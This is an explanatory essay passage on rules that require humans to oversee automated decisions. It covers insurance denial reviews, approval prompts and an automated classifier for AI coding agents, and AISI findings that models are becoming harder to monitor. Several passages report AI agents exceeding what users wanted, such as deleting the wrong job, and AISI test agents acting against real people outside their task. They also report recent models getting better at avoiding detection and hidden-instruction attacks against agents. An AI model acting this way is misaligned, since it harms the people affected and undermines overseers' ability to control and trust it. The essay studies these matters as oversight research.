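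The therapists were right that a chatbot can give dangerous advice to somebody in crisis. But the Illinois law has no procedure for approving a program that proves safe and useful, and it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults, in which those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is a much easier comparison than a human therapist, so one such trial would not justify letting the program work alone.

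According to Khan, unions generally regard human review as protection against job losses. Professional bodies, consumer groups and others have often supported the bills too, so it is hard to tell from a bill's supporters whether it is mainly meant to protect the public or the workforce.

The table compares the main European rules with three of the state laws.

| Law | Does it name the human's job? | Does it measure the job? | How can it change? |
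|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes: monitor, interpret, override and stop | No required catch rate | Oversight must match risk; the Commission reviews the Act and can remove a use from Annex III |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Partly: intervene and hear a challenge | No | Only through the general four-yearly review of the GDPR |
| California, insurance | Yes: decide after considering the patient's circumstances | No, though insurers must periodically review the software's performance | The software must be revised, but the doctor's role is fixed |
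| Illinois, therapy | Yes: conduct therapy and approve AI recommendations | No | No special procedure |
| Virginia, criminal justice | Only in general terms: take part in the decision | No | No special procedure |

Khan's survey describes no state law that requires anyone to count how many of the software's errors the reviewers correct, and none with a sunset or review clause. California's periodic review of the software comes closest to such a count. An insurer could use that review to test the reviewing doctors too, by giving them a sample of denials that independent specialists had already found to be wrong.

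### One second per denial

Many states required doctors to review medical denials well before the recent AI laws. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported how the insurer Cigna had handled these reviews. A program checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, the program marked it for denial and passed it to a company doctor to sign.

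Cigna's doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Reviewing 300,000 denials takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, enough to keep about 75 doctors busy full-time for the two months. An insurer that has to pay for the review therefore has a strong incentive to make it a formality, unless someone checks how the doctors do it.

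Cigna replied that the program dealt with common, inexpensive procedures and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said that the reviews did not deny anybody care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still receive the bill, however. Cigna was in effect arguing that such simple claims did not need a doctor's careful attention. If so, the review was obsolete as well as ceremonial, and the honest course was to ask the states to exempt these claims.

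At 1.2 seconds per case, the doctors were not exercising medical judgment, but that figure does not show how many denials were wrong. An independent doctor would have to read the files for a random sample of denials to find out. Appeals are a poor measure of this because many people would rather pay a modest bill than contest it. According to ProPublica, Cigna once estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal one type of denial.

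Even reviewers with enough time may have little freedom to disagree with the software. In November 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another insurer, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its software predicted. For a 20-day stay, that left a margin of less than five hours. UnitedHealth said the software was only a guide and did not decide what the company covered. But a right to override the software does little to help an employee who has to meet such a target, so California's abandoned ban on performance pressure would have been useful.

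### Can a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Ben Green concluded from research on how people use such software that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often follow bad advice, and when they overrule the software, they may well make the decision worse.

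Green's more serious charge is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate program by promising that an official will always make the final decision. The agency then uses the program without fixing it, and when the program harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a weak reviewer can leave people worse off than no reviewer. If a lender lets software decide alone because a contract requires it, the customer has a right to contest the decision before a person. If the lender adds an employee who glances at each result, and a court accepts this as real involvement, Article 22 no longer applies and the customer loses that right. The SCHUFA judgment makes this approach riskier for lenders but does not rule it out.

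Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides correcting errors. They argue that someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan should be able to put their case to a person, and that somebody should be accountable for the result. Both are among the roles that Crootof and colleagues listed.

This is a good reason to let people appeal, but a weaker reason to have an employee approve every decision beforehand. A customer who appeals often has new information, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody with the same name, and a strong motive to pursue the case, while an employee who confirms thousands of scores has neither. Appeals help only the people who make them, so somebody still needs to recheck a sample of uncontested decisions.

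The case for having someone to hold responsible depends on who that is. Htin describes a social worker who uses a program to assess families. If she overrules it and a child comes to harm, people will blame her for ignoring the data, but if she follows it and it discriminates, they will blame her for that too. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". A 2026 California bill would at least protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. It is more useful to hold the organisation responsible, because it chooses the software and decides how much time the reviewer gets.

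Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead. This could be slow, and it might keep a poor human process in place while officials studied a better automated one. Oversight that worked in a trial might also work less well once reviewers were tired or had more cases. But an insurance regulator could reasonably ask a company for the same kind of evidence before accepting a doctor's signature as a safeguard, and a review that took 1.2 seconds would have been unlikely to pass.

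## People approving the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Cigna's doctors signed one decision per claim, but an agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and its user may have to approve many of them. Developers mostly introduced these approvals by choice, since Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk uses.

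Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve some of its actions. A user types a request, such as fixing a bug, and the model proposes an action. If the action needs permission, the software around the model pauses and displays the command. The user can allow it once, tell the software to stop asking about similar commands, or refuse. The software then runs or drops the command and returns the outcome to the model, which proposes the next action. An agent that shops or handles email can pause in the same way before it makes a payment or sends a message, where a mistake would be harder to undo than a bad edit to a file.

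Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. The user was in the loop in the strict sense, because the work could not continue without her.

The command an agent shows for approval often leaves out the information a person needs to see that it is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs running on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the user had been asked to approve that step, she would have seen a command to delete a job, as she expected. She would have had to look up which job was hers to catch the mistake.

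### Fourteen seconds each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that permission prompts require a developer to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions every day. Suppose she gets 200 prompts in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour. If she spends six minutes of each hour on them and the rest on her own work, each prompt gets about 14 seconds.

A proper check might take a minute, because she has to read the command, look at what it would change and remember what she asked for. The table shows what happens if she runs several agents at once.

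| Agents running | Prompts per hour | Seconds for each, at six minutes an hour | Minutes needed per hour for proper checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 5 | 75 |
| 10 | 250 | 1.4 | 250 |

With three agents, she could not check every prompt properly even if she did nothing else. With ten agents, she has about as much time for each prompt as Cigna's doctors took to sign a denial. Long actions make this worse, since one command can run a script of several hundred lines.

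### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which gave the figure as 93% in an earlier article. This rate cannot show whether users are paying attention, because nearly all the commands may have been safe to approve.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with an AI agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, because the testers who clicked fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest.

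Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). People refused only six commands that the checker would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, but people would still have been interrupted to approve commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in users interrupting its agents less. Even so, the experiment measured the right thing, and a developer would have to be several times as alert as these testers to match the checker.

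Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to requests to approve individual commands, which they may click through after seeing many of them. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks. They may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

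*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that tiredness is only part of the problem, because people who hand their work to an agent also get less practice at it and so become less able to recognise bad work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared to step in when she is most needed.

The paper cites research linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and vigilance. One study found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The study of developers is much more relevant here, because brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether a programmer would notice a dangerous command.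 The paper has no experiment of its own. It is reasonable to fear that people who oversee agents will suffer a lasting loss of skill, but there is still little direct evidence of it.

It also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may count users' approvals as successes when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce smooth, confident summaries, which the next user would check less well.

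One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues in reply that a search engine gives users a page to judge, whereas an agent needs them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Many Claude Code users have adapted, mostly by getting rid of the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who used it from the command line had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

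The paper's remedies are meant to use reviewers' attention more sparingly. An agent can finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit. An employer can rotate reviewers, make them take breaks and have them do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. The employer can also plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. The paper warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. An employer could avoid much of this by reporting only the whole team's catch rate, but then it wouldn't know which reviewers needed rest or training.

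### Letting a program approve

Anthropic responded by no longer asking people to approve most actions. In August 2026, it made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. The table gives the main rules.

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Nobody; the software allows it |
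| Editing files inside the project | Nobody; the user can review and undo the edit later |
| Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages | A separate AI model, called a classifier |
| Any further action after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | The user |

The classifier first applies a quick filter, tuned to block too much, to every action that reaches it, then runs a slower check on whatever the filter flagged. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method.

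In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4%. For the developer with 200 prompts a day, that would mean less than one false alarm a day. But the stages missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly rated the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic called 17% "the honest number" and said the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of important systems.

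Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work in each, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands.

Outside testers found a smaller difference between auto mode and no permission checks. The firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded with permission checks switched off, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the models. OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar automatic reviewer, and about 6% of the attempts against it succeeded.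 OpenAI released a new version after the test.

Under auto mode the user is mostly on the loop. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible if they have few such changes to review and plenty of time, but the experiment gives no reason to expect much from a reviewer when an important change is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reaches the compatible conclusion from its interviews that oversight should match an agent's authority, because a mismatch causes either danger or pointless delay.

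### Does checking take as long as doing the work?

If people stop approving each step, they can still check the finished work. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that this saves anything. They study policing, where forces want general-purpose AI to summarise evidence and draft reports. They argue that a reviewer can find an error in the AI's analysis only if she already knows the right answer, in which case she didn't need the AI, or works it out herself, in which case she has done the job the AI was meant to do. They conclude that the promised savings depend on relaxing the oversight.

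A detective might have 200 pages of interviews and a two-page summary by an AI system. If the summary gives page references, she can check each statement quickly. But she has to read the interviews to discover that the summary left out an alibi, and reading them is most of the work of writing a summary. Relins and Birks are right about omissions but too pessimistic about false statements.

Their claim also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *C* minutes. If the reviewer recognises every failure and redoes each failed task from scratch, she spends an average of *C* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes per task. The agent saves her time only if *C* is less than *pT*.

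OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supplies some values for *p* by estimating how often the company's agents completed its own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for March and October. The last two columns show the longest check that would still save time, for tasks in the middle of each range.

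| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October | Longest worthwhile check, March | Longest worthwhile check, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

If checking a three-hour task takes an hour, using the agent in March would have taken the reviewer about 19 minutes longer than doing the task herself, but in October it would have saved her about 23 minutes. The claim that checking uses up the time saved could therefore have stopped being true of these tasks between March and October. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the claim holds at any success rate.

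Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users. A company could spend much longer checking the monitoring work than the code and still benefit from using the agents, although it has more reason to worry about the code.

Relins and Birks reply persuasively that nobody knows *p* for a police summary. There is no agreed standard for a correct summary, and even programs that pass automatic tests are often unfit for use. They recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI operationally until researchers can evaluate it on particular police tasks and have enough results to show how it behaves. Unlike many of the laws on human review, their proposal describes the evidence that would end the restriction.

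### Longer tasks, faster than people can read

The work that people must supervise has changed quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

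The exact horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart, but the plausible range for the second model was about five to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. A regulator could rely more safely on the speed of change than on any one model's score.

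A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could therefore hand over more than three working days' worth of code within one day. A model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so the reviewer would have about an even chance of receiving work that was wrong.

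Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If those researchers did nothing but check that output, they would have less than 20 minutes for each hour's worth.

Agents are still weaker at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic tests are least helpful for this kind of work, so people have to spend more time checking it.

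### Why a better agent can need more oversight

Agents make fewer mistakes as they improve, which is the obvious reason to loosen approval rules. But people also give better agents bigger jobs and access to more systems, so each mistake can do more damage. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 small tasks wrong, each error costs £100 and a reviewer catches 80% of them. The 20 errors she misses cost £2,000. A better agent gets only 20 of 1,000 tasks wrong, but the tasks are larger and each error costs £5,000. The work is also harder for the reviewer to follow, so she catches only 30% of the errors. The 14 she misses cost £70,000.

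In this invented case the better agent is five times as reliable, yet its uncaught errors cost 35 times as much. A reviewer who still caught 80% of errors would prevent £80,000 of damage, up from £8,000, so the need for good oversight has grown tenfold, but the reviewer has become worse at it. If the better agent instead did the same small tasks as before, with a fifth of the errors, there would be a good argument for checking less.

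The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has evidence that the reviewer's job is getting harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of that evidence is the reasoning a model writes down as it works. AISI reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

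Models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's figures for mathematics problems that models solved without any written working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at avoiding detection in some tests. It still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

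A person who reviews an agent's work also relies on its written reasoning, so she loses evidence when that reasoning reveals less. Anthropic's classifier loses less because it never reads the reasoning. But Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary, since each can catch problems the other misses. The checks on actions therefore have to catch more of the problems that the reasoning no longer reveals.

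In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's earlier review of a different section, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also found that the evidence did not adequately support a conclusion of low risk.

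If risk is low mainly because models aren't very capable, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and a year without a catastrophe is poor evidence that the next model needs less supervision. A company could answer this concern by showing that its safeguards would work even against a more capable model, but METR did not think Anthropic had shown that. Some people inside the industry share the concern. When OpenAI published its September account of how much its agents were doing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

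This supports limiting what agents can reach and checking them in better ways. It doesn't strengthen the case for step-by-step approval, because a person who catches one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard against a more capable agent too. AISI had to make such changes to its own tests. In August it reported that agents with internet access that it was testing for hacking ability had acted against real people outside their assigned task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. By October it was ready to resume most of its testing.

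## What the cases share and where AI differs

The table compares the main cases.

| Human | Job | Who wanted the rule | Obsolete or ceremonial? | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant ahead of a traction engine | Warn riders, signal the driver, help horses | Engine owners conceded it; wary peers probably tightened it | Some of each by the 1870s, depending on the district | Acts of 1878 and 1898 |
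| Attendant ahead of a car | Help horses | Nobody; the 1865 wording happened to cover cars | Probably obsolete, though Britain had little evidence | Commercial pressure, 1896 |
| Trailer attendant | Work the brakes | British government | Obsolete | Exemptions as brakes improved, then repeal |
| Fireman on a diesel | Keep a lookout, check engines, take over | Firemen's union | Mostly obsolete on freight trains | Arbitration, then a national agreement |
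| Second person on a freight train | Run the crew, handle breakdowns | Rail unions | Disputed for lack of data | Still in force, with exceptions |
| Flight engineer | Manage engines and fuel | Unions and regulators | Obsolete on newer jets | Workload tests and accident records |
| Second mammogram reader | Find cancers the first reader missed | Screening programmes | Possibly obsolete for lower-risk mammograms | A randomised trial |
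| Safety driver | Take over from the software | Regulators, and the Teamsters for trucks | Ceremonial in Tempe; hard to justify for Waymo on city streets | Staged permits |
| Doctor reviewing insurance denials | Judge medical need | States, and in California the doctors | Ceremonial at Cigna | Still in force |
| User approving an AI agent's actions | Stop dangerous commands | Developers | Largely ceremonial in Anthropic's test | An automated checker |

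These cases are not a representative sample, because rules that worked and lapsed without dispute leave little record. Some patterns still recur.

Lawmakers often described the machine so broadly that their rule applied to later inventions. The 1865 Act covered petrol cars, and a 1907 Arkansas law required firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fire. A definition can also cover less as technology changes. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that training on this scale would cost about $31 million by 2029, so a company could eventually have trained a model of the scale that worried legislators without coming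 under the bill. Officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but they could not have lowered the cost threshold.

In several cases, operators had to accept an attendant to use the road. Engine owners accepted one in 1865 to escape daytime bans, and Waymo accepted a specialist at the wheel to test in New York City. This kind of bargain makes it hard to find out later whether the attendant is necessary, because the machine has no local record of operating without one. Flight engineers, second radiologists and insurance doctors, by contrast, were doing the work before anyone had a machine to replace them, which is why Swedish researchers could compare a new arrangement with an established one.

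Most defenders of these requirements had jobs or fees to protect as well as a safety argument, but their opponents usually stood to save money, so motive is a poor guide to who was right. The firemen's union was mostly wrong about freight diesels, while simulator results support the pilots' unions' objections to flying alone. Radiologists are an exception to the pattern of professions defending their own work, since one of them led the trial that removed most second readings.

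### The Red Flag Act as an argument against AI rules

The Red Flag Act of 1865 predates the motor car and replaced daytime bans on steam engines with milder terms. That compromise was tolerable for steam engines but became absurd when the law applied it to motor cars, so the history warns against applying rules made for one machine to another. Critics of AI regulation often cite the Act, but usually as a story about panic over the motor car. An op-ed in DC Journal traces it to fear of automobiles and asks whether policymakers are now "red flagging" AI. Human Progress uses the Act in the same way against rules for driverless cars.

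In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), written for the American free-market think tank AEI, Bronwyn Howell argues that people who face an unfamiliar danger tend to regulate a familiar one instead. Lawmakers knew about runaway horses, so they treated the car as if it might bolt, although a driver had far more control over an engine than over a horse. She thinks European and American AI rules repeat the mistake, because they use risk-management tools meant for harms that are already known. She adds that the flag gave people a false sense of security, because while a man warned them of each car, they had no need to learn how to behave around fast ones.

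In 1865, members of Parliament worried that engines would frighten horses, which was reasonable when nearly everyone on the road used them. They were not confusing engines with horses. Howell's argument fits 1896 better, when Parliament required cars to have a bell and give off no visible vapour. Those precautions suited horses and walkers, but collisions at speed were about to become the main danger.

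Her point about learning is plausible, but the evidence is missing. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) goes further, saying that "many more people were harmed" because the law had discouraged learning. It gives no figures, and Britain's official casualty series begins thirty years after the change. People in France also had no experience of fast cars at first, even though France had no flag law. A historian could compare deaths per car in Britain and France in the late 1890s, if good enough records survive.

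In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that AI's great strength is speed, and that most of it is lost if a person must check each decision before it takes effect. He accepts that AI can repeat one error on a large scale, but thinks testing before release, live monitoring and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system would control this better than a reviewer. He also thinks a different AI model could check the first one's work. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect somebody, he would keep a human who can hear that person and change the outcome.

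Palmer's comparison works for 1895, although he writes of cars in 1865. He says AI governance should resemble a car's brakes, which let people drive fast safely. The history of the trailer attendant supports him, because better brakes literally replaced the attendant. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands also supports him, since the automated checker caught far more of them than people did.

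The weakness of this approach is that harm can occur before a correction arrives. Palmer criticises a resolution in which the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection regulators, said that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can get redress only after a decision has affected them. Whether he or the Assembly is right depends largely on whether a quick correction can undo the harm. A bank can reverse a wrongly blocked payment within minutes, but a family may lose its home while an agency reconsiders the family's benefits. A circuit breaker also has to detect that something is wrong. Michigan's fraud program ran smoothly while it made false accusations, and a monitor that did not check whether the accusations were true would have detected no problem.

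Lindsey argues that a rule can prevent the harm it aims at and still fail, because it does more harm than good overall. The Red Flag Act treated a fourteen-ton engine and a one-ton car alike, and lawmakers could have dealt with the danger in less burdensome ways as vehicles improved. He also suggests that, with so many sincere and incompatible proposals for how far ahead the man should walk, a prudent legislature might have concluded "that it was in over its head".

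Several of his historical details are wrong. He calls the 1865 speed limits the world's first numerical ones, but the 1861 Act had already set some. He dates the end of England's national flag requirement to 1896 instead of 1878, and he repeats the poorly sourced story about railway and coach lobbying. He says in a footnote that proving the Acts lost Britain its lead in cars is beyond his scope, and that he needs only to show that people believed they did. One of his citations for that belief is a debate from 1865, before Britain had a car industry.

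None of this damages his main point, and he does favor regulation. He also describes American laws on steamboats and food that were too weak to prevent the harm they addressed, and he faults S.B. 1047 for letting companies release a model without the government first determining that it was safe. He wants regulators with technical expertise, regular review and protection from industry influence. He suggests borrowing the US nuclear regulator's arrangement, in which inspectors have offices at the plants but report to administrators elsewhere.

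An article in Lawfare on AI companions makes a broader case for delay, arguing that lawmakers who act quickly get details wrong and that their errors "harden" into obstacles that outlast the technology. It recommends limiting how long such rules last. The Red Flag Act is a good example of hardening, but it raises a problem for time limits because it was a temporary law that Parliament kept renewing.

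The Act has also inspired a proposal for more regulation. Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, suggested that the law should require an autonomous system to identify itself at the start of any interaction, so that nobody mistakes it for a human. This rule keeps the Act's warning but doesn't require a person to give it. Adding an announcement to a chatbot costs almost nothing, so the rule would do little damage even if it became unnecessary.

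### Why AI is not a traction engine

Road vehicles in this period did not become harder to inspect as they improved. A constable could estimate a car's speed from his window, and an official could tell from a trailer's design whether anybody had to work the brakes. The most capable AI systems, however, are becoming harder to inspect, as AISI found when it studied how well people can monitor them.

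The harm an engine did was also local and visible. A rider knew immediately if an engine frightened his horse, and a fault in one engine did not affect the others. An AI error can affect thousands of people before anybody notices, because every copy of a program has the same flaw. Some victims never find out, such as a job applicant whom software ranks last and who assumes that the other candidates were better. The developer can at least correct every copy at once, which no engine maker could do.

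The flag carrier could also see round a bend that hid the road from the driver, because he walked sixty yards ahead. Many people who check AI lack this advantage. A developer who approves an agent's command often has less information about it than the agent has already gathered, and a bank that received SCHUFA's score did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. People with their own information, such as a doctor who has examined the patient or an official hearing an appeal, are better placed.

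But many AI uses are narrow and measurable, and for these the comparison with road vehicles mostly holds. The Swedish researchers could evaluate the program by counting the cancers that appeared within two years, without understanding how it scored a mammogram. Driverless cars are even closer to the vehicles of 1896, since their crashes happen in public and police and insurers keep records. One difference became clear during San Francisco's power cut, when many cars sent requests for help at the same time.

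A general-purpose agent is much harder to judge in this way, because its tasks vary and people often disagree about what a correct result would be. It also changes quickly. At the pace METR reported, the length of the tasks AI models can complete will grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a two-year follow-up like the Swedish one would describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

The Red Flag Act is therefore a fair warning against making radiologists double-check a well-tested program forever, but a much weaker argument for leaving general-purpose agents unsupervised. The history of the motor car does not show that supervising these agents is unnecessary, and if people are bad at it, that is a reason to look for better supervision.

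### Nuclear launch and lethal weapons

In most of the cases in the table, a good enough machine would remove the main reason for requiring a human, but this isn't true of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, so nobody could measure how often a launch program was right. Even if somebody could, many people would think that a decision to kill millions should belong to a person who has to answer for it. Each nuclear power also benefits from knowing that its rival's missiles launch only on a human order.

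In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a briefing published by The American Presidency Project, a US official said the two countries had never made this statement before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The leaders gave up little by making the statement, because they were protecting a human role that neither side had proposed to remove, which is easier than restoring one later.

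Congress wrote a similar commitment into the annual defence act for 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. No union backed the human's role here, but the advocacy group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped to develop the provision.

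The section is a statement of policy with no penalty or inspection, and its key phrase is about carrying out the decision. Biden's own position was broader. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that he wanted a human "in the loop" both to inform such decisions and to execute them.

The difference matters because a president could give every order himself and still have little control. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and briefing him take up part of that time. Suppose an AI system filters the warning data, estimates the size of the attack and ranks the possible responses. With a few minutes left, he may simply choose the top-ranked one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that control requires, among other things, working ways to sense what is happening, decide and intervene, with enough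 capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. This president can intervene, but he depends on the software for his view of events and lacks the time to question it.

Competence therefore still matters, even if it isn't the main reason for having a human. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He could recognize the error because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellite.

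US policy on other weapons is looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A rule for such weapons could repeat either definitional mistake, covering simple old systems or missing new ones.

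The US government has meanwhile been expanding its support for these weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the annual defence act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The act also requires senior Pentagon officials to form a committee to set policy on evaluating AI. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval does not make them law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance setting deadlines for the command followed two months later.

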